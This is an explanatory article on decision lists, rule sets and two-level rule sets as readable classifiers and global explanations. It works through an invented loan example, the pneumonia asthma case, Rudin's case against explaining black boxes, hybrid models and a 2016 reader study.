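# Decision lists and rule sets as global explanations: how they are built, what accuracy they cost and where they fail

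## What decision lists, rule sets and global explanations are

A classifier uses the description of a case to assign it to one of a few classes, for example a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". Machine learning produces classifiers from past cases whose classes are already recorded. Many of the resulting models combine so many numbers that no reader can follow them, and others are secret because a company owns them. Both kinds are called black boxes. Decision lists and rule sets instead state a classifier as a few if-then rules, which a person can read in full and apply by hand.

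Researchers use decision lists and rule sets in two ways. Some use the rules to make predictions in place of a black box. Others keep the black box and fit rules to its outputs to describe how it behaves. Decision lists and rule sets are defined the same way in both cases. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey of the wider field, Vidal and Ferry (2026) reserve "transparency" for models that people can inspect directly and "explainability" for techniques that produce an explanation, usually afterwards and possibly without access to the model's inner workings.

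### Rules, lists and sets

A condition is a test on one feature of a case, such as "age at least 50". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and predicts the same class for every case that meets all of them. Those cases are the rule's cover. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) counts only cases in a dataset, while *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) counts every possible case except those that background knowledge excludes, such as an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000. Under the second definition, two rules can both cover a case that is not in the dataset.

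A decision list, called a "rule list" in some papers, is an ordered list of rules. The reader starts at the top, and the first rule whose conditions hold determines the prediction. The last rule, called the default rule, has no conditions and assigns a class to every case that no earlier rule covers.

A rule set (or "decision set") has no order, and each rule is meant to make sense on its own. In the narrow sense of the term, which Vidal and Ferry use, all the rules predict the same class. A case that satisfies at least one rule gets that class, and the default rule assigns all other cases to the other class. In the wider sense, which Lakkaraju and colleagues use, each rule can predict any class, so one set can describe, say, six diseases. Rules overlap when more than one covers the same case. If those rules predict different classes, the overlap is conflicting (Siala and colleagues call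 it "negative"), and the set needs a way to break the tie. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the rule that had scored best on the training data, and assigned the most common class to cases that no rule covered. On their datasets, between 14% and 22% of cases needed the tie-break or the default. Some researchers also nest rules in a two-level rule set, where outer conditions select a group of cases and inner rules predict within it.

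### A worked example: 100 loans

An invented set of 100 past loans shows how these parts work. The lender recorded three yes/no features of each borrower: M (missed a payment before), J (at least two years in the job) and I (high income). Borrowers repaid 65 of the loans.

| Borrower has | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | List below predicts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M only | 10 | 1 | 9 | default | 1 |
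| M and I | 10 | 3 | 7 | default | 3 |
| M and J | 8 | 3 | 5 | default | 3 |
| M, J and I | 12 | 9 | 3 | repay | 3 |
| none of the three | 12 | 7 | 5 | repay | 5 |
| I only | 16 | 14 | 2 | repay | 2 |
| J only | 14 | 11 | 3 | repay | 3 |
| J and I | 18 | 17 | 1 | repay | 1 |

The following decision list classifies them:

1. If M and not J, predict default.
2. Else if M and not I, predict default.
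3. Else predict repay.

Rule 1 covers 20 loans, of which borrowers repaid 4. Rule 2 covers 8 more, of which borrowers repaid 3. The default rule covers the other 72, of which 14 ended in default. That makes 4 + 3 + 14 = 21 errors, or an accuracy of 79%. No classifier using only these three features can make fewer errors. It must give the same answer for every loan in a row of the table, so it makes at least as many errors in that row as there are loans in the smaller group, and the smaller groups add up to 21. To do better, the lender would have to record something else about its borrowers.

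### Why a list is a hierarchy

On its own, rule 2 covers 18 loans, the 10 with M only and the 8 with both M and J. In the list, it decides only the 8, because rule 1 has already taken the other 10. Rule 2 therefore means "M and J and not I", although its text doesn't mention J. A rule in a list applies only when every rule above it has failed, which is why Lakkaraju and colleagues contrast unordered rules with a hierarchy. In their medical example, the text of the third rule predicts diabetes for anyone aged 60 or over whose body-mass index passes a threshold. Because of the two rules above it, it applies only to patients who have no flagged risk of depression and are not smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness.

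In the loan list, this dependence does little harm. Rules 1 and 2 predict the same class, so they don't conflict on the 10 loans they both cover, and they would work equally well as an unordered set with "repay" as the default. Another list makes the same predictions, but its rules are harder to interpret separately: "if J and I, repay; else if M, default; else repay". Someone who reads "if M, default" alone would apply it to all 40 borrowers with a missed payment, including 12 who the list predicts will repay, 9 of whom did. Without the order, the first two rules would conflict on those 12 loans.

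Rivest (1987) introduced decision lists in *Learning Decision Lists* and described them as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. In the second loan list, for example, missed payments point to default, except for borrowers with both a settled job and a high income. This way of writing the classifier is compact, but the reader has to remember the exceptions while reading the rest of the list.

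### Global and local explanations, accuracy and fidelity

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, while a local explanation explains one prediction. The loan list is a global explanation. For a borrower with a clean record, a settled job and a high income, a local explanation of "repay" could be "no missed payment", since that fact alone guarantees the prediction. "Settled job and high income" would also work.

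The formal literature also uses "global" in a narrower sense. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, apply it to any pattern of feature values that guarantees a given class. By that definition, "M and not J" is a global explanation of "default", although it misses 8 of the 28 loans that the list classifies as "default". Below, a global explanation means a description of the whole model.

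When the rules describe a black box, they form a surrogate, which is a simple model trained to copy the black box's outputs. A local surrogate has to match the black box only near one case, while a global surrogate has to match it everywhere. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth over regions where the black box behaves differently.

A surrogate can be judged on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, here whether the borrower repaid. Fidelity is agreement with the model it imitates, which evaluators commonly measure by comparing the two models' outputs, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). Suppose that a lender's secret model refuses everyone with a missed payment and accepts everyone else. On the 100 loans it makes 27 errors. The surrogate "if M, default; else repay" has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 73%. The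 three-line list above is more accurate, at 79%, but it disagrees with the secret model about 12 borrowers, so its fidelity is 88%. A lender who wants good decisions should prefer the list, but an auditor who wants to know what the secret model does should prefer the surrogate, because it reproduces all the model's decisions, including the wrong ones.

Burger (2026) also concludes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors, so fidelity and accuracy need separate assessment. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical values. Several surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

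### What a decision list can express

Rivest asked which classifiers a decision list can represent if each rule has at most k conditions and every feature is yes/no. He compared these lists with two older forms, decision trees and disjunctions. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, branches on the result and predicts a class at the end of each path. Its depth is the number of tests on its longest path. A disjunction joins rules for a single class with "or", so it is a rule set in the narrow sense.

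Lists with at most k conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth k and disjunctions of k-condition rules can, and more. A disjunction becomes a list when one writes its rules in any order and adds a default rule for the other class. A tree becomes a disjunction when one writes a rule for each branch that ends in the chosen class. Lists can also express an "and" of clauses that each offer up to k alternatives. The negation of such a formula is a disjunction, so one can write the list for the negation and then swap the two classes throughout.

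In the loan example, ordering the rules allows each rule to have a single condition. This list makes the same predictions as before: "if not M, repay; else if not J, default; else if not I, default; else repay". An unordered set for one class cannot do this with single conditions, because "not J" and "not I" signal default only when M also holds. A tree needs a depth of three. Rivest used the same list, with different feature names, to prove the point for k = 1.

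Rivest's proof contained a mistake for larger k, which Kohavi and Benson (1993) found and repaired in *Research Note on Decision Lists*. Rivest had assumed that if four conditions together guarantee a class, and all four are needed, then any disjunction for that class must have a rule with at least four conditions. Kohavi and Benson gave a case where rules of three conditions are enough. The theorem still holds, and they also proved a stronger one. For any number of features above two, some decision list with at most two conditions per rule expresses a classifier that a disjunction can state only if one of its rules tests every feature.

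Trees, lists and sets have equal expressive power, as Lakkaraju and colleagues remark, but only if rules can be as long as necessary. If rule length is limited, as a human reader will probably want, lists can represent more functions than trees or sets.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) recounts a later observation by Avrim Blum that the number of conditions each rule in a list needs to match a tree depends on the tree's rank, which is roughly the depth of the largest fully branching tree inside it. The loan tree has depth three but rank one, so one condition per rule is enough. A tree with 1,024 leaves has rank at most ten, so a list with up to ten conditions per rule can replace it, however deep it is.

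None of these results limits the number of rules. Rivest also showed that a disjunction of k rules, however long the rules are, is equivalent to a decision list with at most k conditions per rule. Converting three rules of ten conditions each in this way can produce a list of 1,000 rules, which is too long to be readable.

### Learning a list from examples

The 1987 paper also proved that a computer can learn such lists efficiently. The method searches all combinations of up to k conditions for one whose covered examples all have the same class. It adds that combination to the list as the next rule, removes the examples it covers and repeats. It never has to undo a choice, because a list that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them. The method is efficient only for small k, because the work grows with the number of combinations. Servedio states the running time as n to a power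 proportional to k, for n features. With 30 features, there are 1,800 non-contradictory combinations of one or two conditions and about five million of up to five.

A list that fits past examples might still fail on new ones. The guarantee against this comes from a counting argument. A classifier that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. If there are F candidate classifiers, the chance that any bad one fits is at most F(1 − ε)^m. To push that below δ, it is enough to have

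m ≥ (1/ε)(ln F + ln(1/δ)).

Three yes/no features allow only 2^8 = 256 classifiers, so 86 examples are enough to be 95% confident that any classifier that fits them all errs on at most 10% of new cases. For decision lists with at most a fixed number k of conditions per rule, the logarithm of the number of possible lists (ln F) grows only polynomially with the number of features, and so does the number of examples needed.

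Rivest noted that the method may not return the shortest list, and that finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The method also requires that some list fit every example, which is arguably the more serious restriction. No list fits the 100 loans because every row of the table contains both outcomes, so the method would stop before writing its first rule.

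Rivest left the case of noisy examples open. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, report that efficient methods exist when chance alone flips the recorded classes, usually with the same probability for every example. The loans do not look like this, since the smaller group makes up 1 in 18 of one row and 5 in 12 of another. Feldman and colleagues proved that, without any assumption about the errors, it is NP-hard to find a list that agrees with noticeably more than half of the examples, even if a single rule agrees with almost all of them. This result concerns the worst case as the number of features grows. For the loans, anyone can find the best classifier by taking the majority in each of eight rows, but 30 yes/no features would give more than a billion rows.

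## Deciding whether the rules should replace a model or describe it

A rule list states the whole policy, so people can review it before the model makes its first decision. A local explanation covers only one case, so a reviewer who relies on local explanations has to sample cases and may miss the bad ones. Suppose a model misjudges a group that makes up 2% of patients. A reviewer who reads explanations for 50 random patients has a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. If one does appear, the reviewer may mistake the problem for an oddity of that case, whereas a rule would identify the whole group.

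A written policy also gives people something to contest. If the loan list refuses a borrower under "M and not J", the borrower can dispute the fact (the payment arrived on time) or the rule (4 of the 20 borrowers it covers repaid). Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considered European rules under which people could contest automated decisions. He concluded that an explanation must make claims that can be shown to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they are. Rules that make the decisions can meet both requirements. If the rules only describe a black box, the lender can reply that its model doesn't use them.

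### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a fault that came to light through rules is from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project of the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.)

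The team also tried a rule-learning program, which was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner.

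The records contained only outcomes after that treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care and 6% with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If nearly all the asthmatics receive intensive care, their recorded death rate is about 6%, and an accurate model will rate them safer than average. A hospital that withheld intensive care because of this rating would expose them to the 25% risk. Measuring accuracy on test data would not reveal the problem, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

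The rule described the data correctly. Caruana pointed out that an insurer forecasting deaths would want a model that includes the pattern. The rule becomes dangerous only when someone uses the forecast to decide who needs treatment, so a reviewer has to know what a rule will be used for as well as its text.

The rules in this case neither replaced the network nor described it. The program learned them from patients' outcomes, not from the network's outputs, so they were not a surrogate, and the team only inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but anyone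 could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. This newer kind of readable model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, a black box in which many decision trees vote. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease that did not appear in the rules of the 1990s. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) used additive models on pneumonia records from 1989 and found jumps in the risk of death at certain levels of a blood test, a sign that doctors change treatment at a threshold. The pneumonia case is strong evidence for reading a model before using it, but weaker evidence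 for rules in particular, because the short list of rules revealed only one of at least three faults.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The pneumonia team had readable alternatives and chose one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should nearly always do so. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published in 2019, argues roughly as follows:

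1. To explain a black box, people usually build a second model that copies most of its behaviour.
2. If the copy agreed with the black box on every input, it would do the same job in readable form, and nobody would need the black box.
3. If the copy disagrees on some inputs, it is wrong about them. With 90% agreement it is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who can't tell when can trust neither the copy nor the black box.
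4. For data with meaningful features, a readable model can usually match the black box's accuracy if analysts put in the work.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim about accuracy. Without it, the choice would be between an imperfect explanation and worse predictions, and neither would be obviously right. Rudin based the claim partly on her own projects. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. She had worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and financial risk without finding a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and adds that most people who use machine learning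 never try to build a readable model. If so, the lack of a readable model in a field is poor evidence that none would work.

Rudin also objected to the word "explanation", because a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. She preferred "summaries of predictions".

Her practical arguments concern COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and judges who could read the model would see that they had to consider it themselves. The tool also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each input, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a rule list that uses three features.

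Disagreement between the two models is less reason for distrust when someone can run both on a case and see whether they agree. In the loan example, the three-line list and the lender's secret model disagreed only about borrowers with a missed payment, a settled job and a high income. An auditor with access to the secret model's outputs could identify that group and investigate it. Rudin's objection still applies fully to someone who sees only the surrogate, as a refused borrower would.

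### Replies to Rudin

**The black box may belong to someone else.** Where no law restricts black boxes, a regulator or a journalist can describe a lender's model but can't replace it. Even a perfect copy would be useful to them, because it would reveal a policy that the lender keeps secret. Rudin reported that a three-rule decision list was as accurate as COMPAS on Florida data, and that such evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. She proposed a law that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate readable methods are. Rudin conceded that the strict version, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from useful work.

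**The black box may be more accurate.** Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, argued that readable models sometimes match black boxes but are more often less accurate on complicated tasks. On their four datasets, the best black box beat the best tree, rule list or rule set by 1.2 to 9.6 percentage points. Lipton warned that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care. He noted that describing a black box afterwards does not reduce its accuracy, although the description can be misleading.

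The pneumonia case shows why a lead in accuracy can be hard to interpret. The network's AUC measured how well it predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care. The hospital needed to know who would die without that care, which no score on those records could measure. When the test matches the task, as it might for an insurer, higher accuracy is a much stronger reason to keep the model instead of replacing it with rules.

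**An imperfect summary can still reveal faults.** *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) says that global explanations can help experts detect systematic biases and confounding variables, but cautions that even a close approximation may behave very differently from the model on some inputs. The asthma rule supports the first point. It came from a model that was less accurate than the network and wasn't built to copy it, yet it raised the right question. Someone with access to the network could have tested whether it had learned the same pattern by changing "asthma" from yes to no for the same patients and seeing whether the predicted risk rose. A suspicious rule is therefore a useful lead even if the surrogate is imperfect. But a surrogate with no suspicious rules offers much less reassurance, as the missed patterns for chest pain and heart disease show.

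A more recent argument on Rudin's side concerns the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set, and that another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently. This is a good reason not to read a surrogate as an account of why borrowers default. It matters less to an auditor, who wants to know about the model the lender uses. The argument also applies to rule lists that make the decisions themselves, unless something beyond accuracy singles out one list.

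### Lipton's objection: "interpretable" has no single meaning

Rudin's advice depends on people being able to tell which models are readable. Lipton argued that researchers use "interpretable" for several properties and rarely say which one they mean. He distinguished three ways a model can be transparent: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, each part of it has an intuitive meaning, or people understand how the learning algorithm behaves.

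Rules don't automatically have any of these properties. A list may be too long to understand as a whole but still quick to apply to one case if an early rule matches. Lipton concluded that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rules built from obscure features don't have intuitive parts, and even when the features are familiar, a rule in a list depends on the rules above it.

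Rudin agreed that no all-purpose definition exists. She treated interpretability as a set of constraints that depend on the field, and for tabular data she often measured it by the number of terms in the model. That works for an analyst who knows the users. It is harder to write into law, because a regulator who enforced her strict rule would have to decide whether a 40-rule list counts as readable, and that decision could determine whether a company may sell its product. The definition was still unsettled when *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reviewed the question.

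### Hybrid models

A hybrid model replaces a black box with rules for only some cases. It checks each case against a few rules and uses the black box only if none applies. When a rule applies, it determines the output, so there is no need to measure how faithfully it describes the model. The cases left to the black box are as opaque as before.

Wang and Lin need only the black box's predictions and the true classes to fit the rules. Their method looks for rules that are accurate, few in number and applicable to many cases. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, let the user set a minimum share of cases for the rules to decide. Subject to that minimum, one version of their method finds the rules with the lowest value of

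error rate + λ × (number of rules) + β × (share sent to the black box).

Here λ is the penalty for each additional rule, and β is so small that it only breaks ties. This version trains the black box first, then learns rules to correct some of its mistakes. Another version learns the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover.

Wang (2018), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, found that one to five rules could take over many cases from a black box with no loss of accuracy. Depending on the black box, the share was 89–91% for credit card defaults, 65–82% for reoffending and 10–26% for hospital readmission of diabetes patients. The table lists individual hybrids from all three works.

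| Task | Decided by rules | Hybrid's accuracy | Black box alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 42.7% | 68.1% | lower | Ferry and colleagues |
| Employment | 70.1% | 74.0% | about the same | Ferry and colleagues |
| Income above $50,000 | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% | Wang and Lin |
| Juvenile delinquency | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% | Wang and Lin |
| Failure of medical fundraising | 82% | 77% | 96% | Wang |

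The loss in the fundraising example is large partly because the rules used only what was known when an appeal started, while the neural network also used data from the appeal's first week. Elsewhere, rules could often decide most cases, though not all, with little loss of accuracy. On the juvenile data, accuracy stayed almost flat until rules decided roughly 70–80% of cases, then fell quickly. On two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police stops, Wang and Lin found that accuracy fell steadily as the rules' share of cases rose.

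Hybrids can even be slightly more accurate than the black box, as on the reoffending data, probably because simple rules are less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample. But comparing hybrids only with a black box can make them look better than they are. On the income data, an ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0%, without a black box. The hybrid's advantage was that its readable part had only two rules.

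The share of cases decided by rules also doesn't show which people the rules cover. In the loan example, a hybrid could apply "if not M, repay" to 60 borrowers and send the other 40 to a black box. Every refusal would then come from the black box, so the people with most reason to contest a decision would have no rule to contest. This happened in one of Wang's models for the juvenile data, where a single rule covered 78% of cases and always predicted "no delinquency", so only the black box could predict that a young person would offend.

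Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, examined this problem across demographic groups, using four hybrid methods and three datasets. For each model, they measured the largest difference between groups in the share of cases decided by rules. In some models the difference approached 100 percentage points, meaning that rules decided nearly every case in one group and the black box decided nearly every case in another. The differences were usually largest when rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. On the COMPAS data, one method generally used rules for a smaller share of African-American defendants than of defendants in other groups.

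When Jabbar Zare and colleagues capped the difference at five points during training, it also shrank on new data, with little effect on accuracy. But equally accurate hybrids often differed in whether they used a rule or the black box for a given person, and they differed about as much with the cap as without it.

### Use in real decisions

There is little evidence of learned decision lists and rule sets being used to make real decisions. The pneumonia team used rules to find a fault and then chose logistic regression. The short list that matched COMPAS did not replace it. Wang's fundraising hybrid used a company's records of 51,228 appeals, but the published result is only a test on past cases. In 2023, Ferry and colleagues called hybrids under-used, and the 2026 experiments on fairness still relied on public benchmark data about US residents and Florida defendants.

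Other readable models are in wide use. According to Rudin, physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems, in which the user adds up a few points for a patient. Lipton noted that the credit-scoring company FICO has trained models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Experts have also written rules by hand since the 1970s. Institutions' reluctance to use short, readable models therefore can't be the whole reason learned rules are rare.

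Rudin suggested two other reasons. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a list that anyone can copy, and many of the organisations that could use the free software for learning such lists have no analysts trained to build a readable model.

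## Choosing between a list, a set and a two-level set

Accuracy is unlikely to settle the choice between a list, a set and a two-level set. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compared decision lists with decision trees on 13 datasets, in a setting where both could leave some cases undecided. It found no evidence of a difference in accuracy when both were carefully tuned and decided the same share of cases. On the three largest datasets, the gap was at most 0.4 percentage points. The forms differ much more in what a reader has to do to understand the rules.

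### What "else" adds to a rule

This list makes the same predictions as the first loan list:

1. If M, J and I, predict repay.
2. Else if M, predict default.
3. Else predict repay.

As in the earlier list with an exception, rule 2 appears to cover all 40 borrowers with a missed payment but decides only 28 of them. The default rate was 60% among the 40 and 75% among the 28, so someone who reads rule 2 alone will misjudge both whom it applies to and how reliable it is. Its full meaning is "if M, and either not J or not I, predict default".

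These hidden conditions build up as the list gets longer. Lakkaraju and colleagues measure the length of a rule in a list by adding its own conditions to those of every rule above it. They print a six-rule list for medical diagnosis that contains 10 conditions, or 1.7 per rule, but the average is 6.7 by their measure. The seven-rule set beside it contains 18 conditions, or 2.6 per rule, so its rules are shorter than the list's once the reader has filled in what "else" stands for.

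Whether that matters depends on the reader's task. A loan officer who applies the list to one borrower starts at the top and stops at the first match. If the officer reaches rule 2, rule 1 has already failed, so the officer has no negation to work out. An auditor who wants to know which borrowers the lender refuses has to work out every negation.

### What it costs to remove the order

One way to remove the order is to write each hidden negation into the rule it affects. This can make the model much longer, because negating an "and" gives an "or", which a single rule cannot contain.

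Suppose that the first rule in a list has the conditions a, b and c. It can fail in three ways that don't overlap: a is false; a is true but b is false; or a and b are true but c is false. In the same way, the negation of any rule with k conditions splits into k disjoint pieces. The second rule in the list may therefore need k separate versions, one for each piece. The third rule applies only when both rules above it fail, which gives k × k combinations. The i-th rule can need up to

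k^(i − 1)

disjoint rules. With two conditions per rule, the first five rules need up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a list of five can become a set of 31. Writing out the default rule in the same way could add another 32.

Allowing the new rules to overlap doesn't always reduce their number. Suppose that all the rules test different features and that the first four predict a different class from the fifth. A case that meets the fifth rule's conditions can fail exactly one of the two conditions in each earlier rule in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. A new rule that covered two of these 16 patterns of failure could not test the conditions on which they differ. It would then also cover a case that meets both conditions of an earlier rule, and the list assigns that case to the other class. The fifth rule therefore needs 16 replacements, one for each pattern.

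Many lists grow less when converted to a set. In the loan list, rule 1 has three conditions, so rule 2 could need three versions, but one is impossible because it would require both M and not M. The other two are "M and not J" and "M, J and not I". If the set may contain overlapping rules for the same class, a rule also doesn't need to negate earlier rules that predict its class.

Decision trees leave less implicit, because each path already contains every test that leads to its prediction. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives an upper bound of 2^(L − 1) rules of L conditions for converting a tree of depth L, so a tree of depth three needs at most four rules. The resulting rules may still be longer than necessary. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that some conditions on a path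 may serve only to maintain the tree structure.

### Gaps and ties in rule sets

Rule sets have their own drawbacks. Suppose the lender uses three rules: "if M and not J, default", "if M and not I, default" and "if not M, repay". No rule covers the 12 borrowers who have a missed payment, a settled job and a high income. The lender can cover them with a default rule or add a fourth rule, "if J and I, repay". With the fourth rule, the set has four rules and seven conditions. The list above has only two rules and four conditions, plus its default.

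The lender can use a shorter set if it accepts ties. For example, the set could contain "if M, default" and "if J and I, repay", with "repay" as the default. The two rules conflict on the same 12 borrowers, so the prediction for them depends on how the set breaks ties. Lakkaraju and colleagues rank rules by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the cases a rule covers that belong to its class) and recall (the share of the class's cases that the rule covers). On the 100 loans, the missed-payment rule scores 0.64 and the other rule 0.55. The set would therefore predict default for all 12 borrowers, 9 of whom repaid, and make 27 errors in total.

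Some other methods rank rules by accuracy. The missed-payment rule correctly classifies 24 of its 40 borrowers, and the other rule 26 of its 30. With this ranking, the set accepts the 12 borrowers and makes 21 errors. The printed rules are the same in both cases, so a refused borrower could not tell from them which policy the lender follows.

For this reason Yang and van Leeuwen argue that most rule sets are not truly unordered. A rule that can lose a tie has a hidden clause, "unless a higher-ranked rule also applies", which is harder to trace than "else" because the reader can't see the ranking. Of the 15 earlier methods they classified, six put the rules or the classes in an explicit order, four break ties with a hidden ranking, two average the predictions of the rules that apply, and three avoid conflict by writing rules for only one class.

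Yang and van Leeuwen's rules predict probabilities. When several rules cover a case, the model bases its estimate on all past cases that meet at least one of them. In the loan example, 58 borrowers meet one or both rules, and 33 of them repaid, so the model would give the 12 disputed borrowers a 57% chance of repaying. Neither rule takes precedence, but the estimate is well below the 75% of those 12 who repaid. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that overlaps are often too small to give reliable estimates of their own. They also prove that the model fits less well when overlapping rules disagree, so the learning method favours rules that agree.

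Writing rules for only one class removes conflicts but leaves the other class without an explanation. In *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021) give an example rule set that predicts a low risk of heart disease for anyone who is 50 or under, doesn't smoke, or has both low cholesterol and low blood pressure. To find out who is not at low risk, a reader has to negate all three rules, which gives smokers over 50 whose cholesterol or blood pressure isn't low.

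The choice of which class to write rules for therefore affects who receives a reason. If the lender writes rules for "repay" ("not M" and "J and I"), a refused borrower learns only that no rule applied. If it writes rules for "default" ("M and not J" and "M and not I"), every refused borrower has at least one rule to contest. Rules for "default" are therefore better for a lender that has to justify refusals.

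### Two-level rule sets

A two-level rule set first divides the cases into groups and then gives separate rules for each group. One version of the loan policy is:

- **If J (settled job):** if M and not I, default; if not M, repay; if I, repay.
- **If not J:** if M, default; if not M, repay.

A two-level set can express only what an ordinary set can. Joining each outer condition to its inner rules with "and" produces an ordinary set of five rules with 11 conditions in total. The two-level version needs eight, because each outer condition appears only once. The saving grows with the number of inner rules in each group.

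The main advantage of a two-level set is that it makes groups easy to compare. In the example, a missed payment always leads to refusal for borrowers without a settled job, but for borrowers with a settled job it does so only if their income is low. An auditor would have to piece this together from the list. A borrower who has a settled job can also ignore the second block.

The outer conditions determine which comparison is easy to make. A lender interested in missed payments could use M as the outer condition and see at once that everyone with a clean record gets a loan. MUSE, a method for extracting rules from black-box models, lets the user choose the outer features.

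The inner rules still depend on context, because "If M, default" is wrong for some borrowers outside its block. However, the reader has to remember only the heading above the rule, not a series of failed rules. Gaps and ties can also occur at both levels. If the outer conditions were "settled job" and "high income", some borrowers would meet both and others neither. Splitting on one yes/no feature, as above, avoids this at the outer level.

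### The 2016 reader experiment

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people understand sets better than lists. They recruited 47 students from a Stanford data-mining course, who already knew how "and", "or" and if-then statements work. Each student saw either a rule set from the team's own method, which rewards short rules with little overlap, or a decision list from an existing method. Both methods learned from the same medical records to diagnose each patient with one of six diseases.

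Each student answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a particular disease. Each also wrote two plain-language descriptions of which patients the rules assign to a disease. Two evaluators marked every description, and the team excluded the roughly one in ten on which the evaluators disagreed.

| Measure | Rule set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
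| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The mistakes fit the explanation based on hidden negations. Students with the list often ignored the rules above the one they were explaining, or described one disease by the absence of another. Students in both groups sometimes gave only one of several rules for a disease.

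The gap in correct descriptions is too large to be chance, since the standard errors were only six points, but it is less clear how much of the gap is due to the form. The researchers were testing their own method, and the two models differed in their rules as well as their form. The list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. The times and word counts for descriptions are also weak evidence, because they include only correct answers, and the list had at most about eight of those if half the students saw it.

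The questions may have favoured the set too. In the researchers' printed example set, a smoker over 60 with a respiratory illness and a high enough body-mass index meets both a rule for lung cancer and a rule for diabetes. The tie-break then decides the prediction, so meeting the lung cancer rule does not guarantee a prediction of lung cancer. The marking guidelines required descriptions to respect "and", "or" and if-then but did not mention ties, so students who ignored ties may have received full marks.

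The experiment also did not test classifying one fully described case, the task for which lists seem best suited. Its results support using a set when people need to describe a class or reason from partial information. They are little help in choosing a format for a nurse or loan officer who only needs the next prediction.

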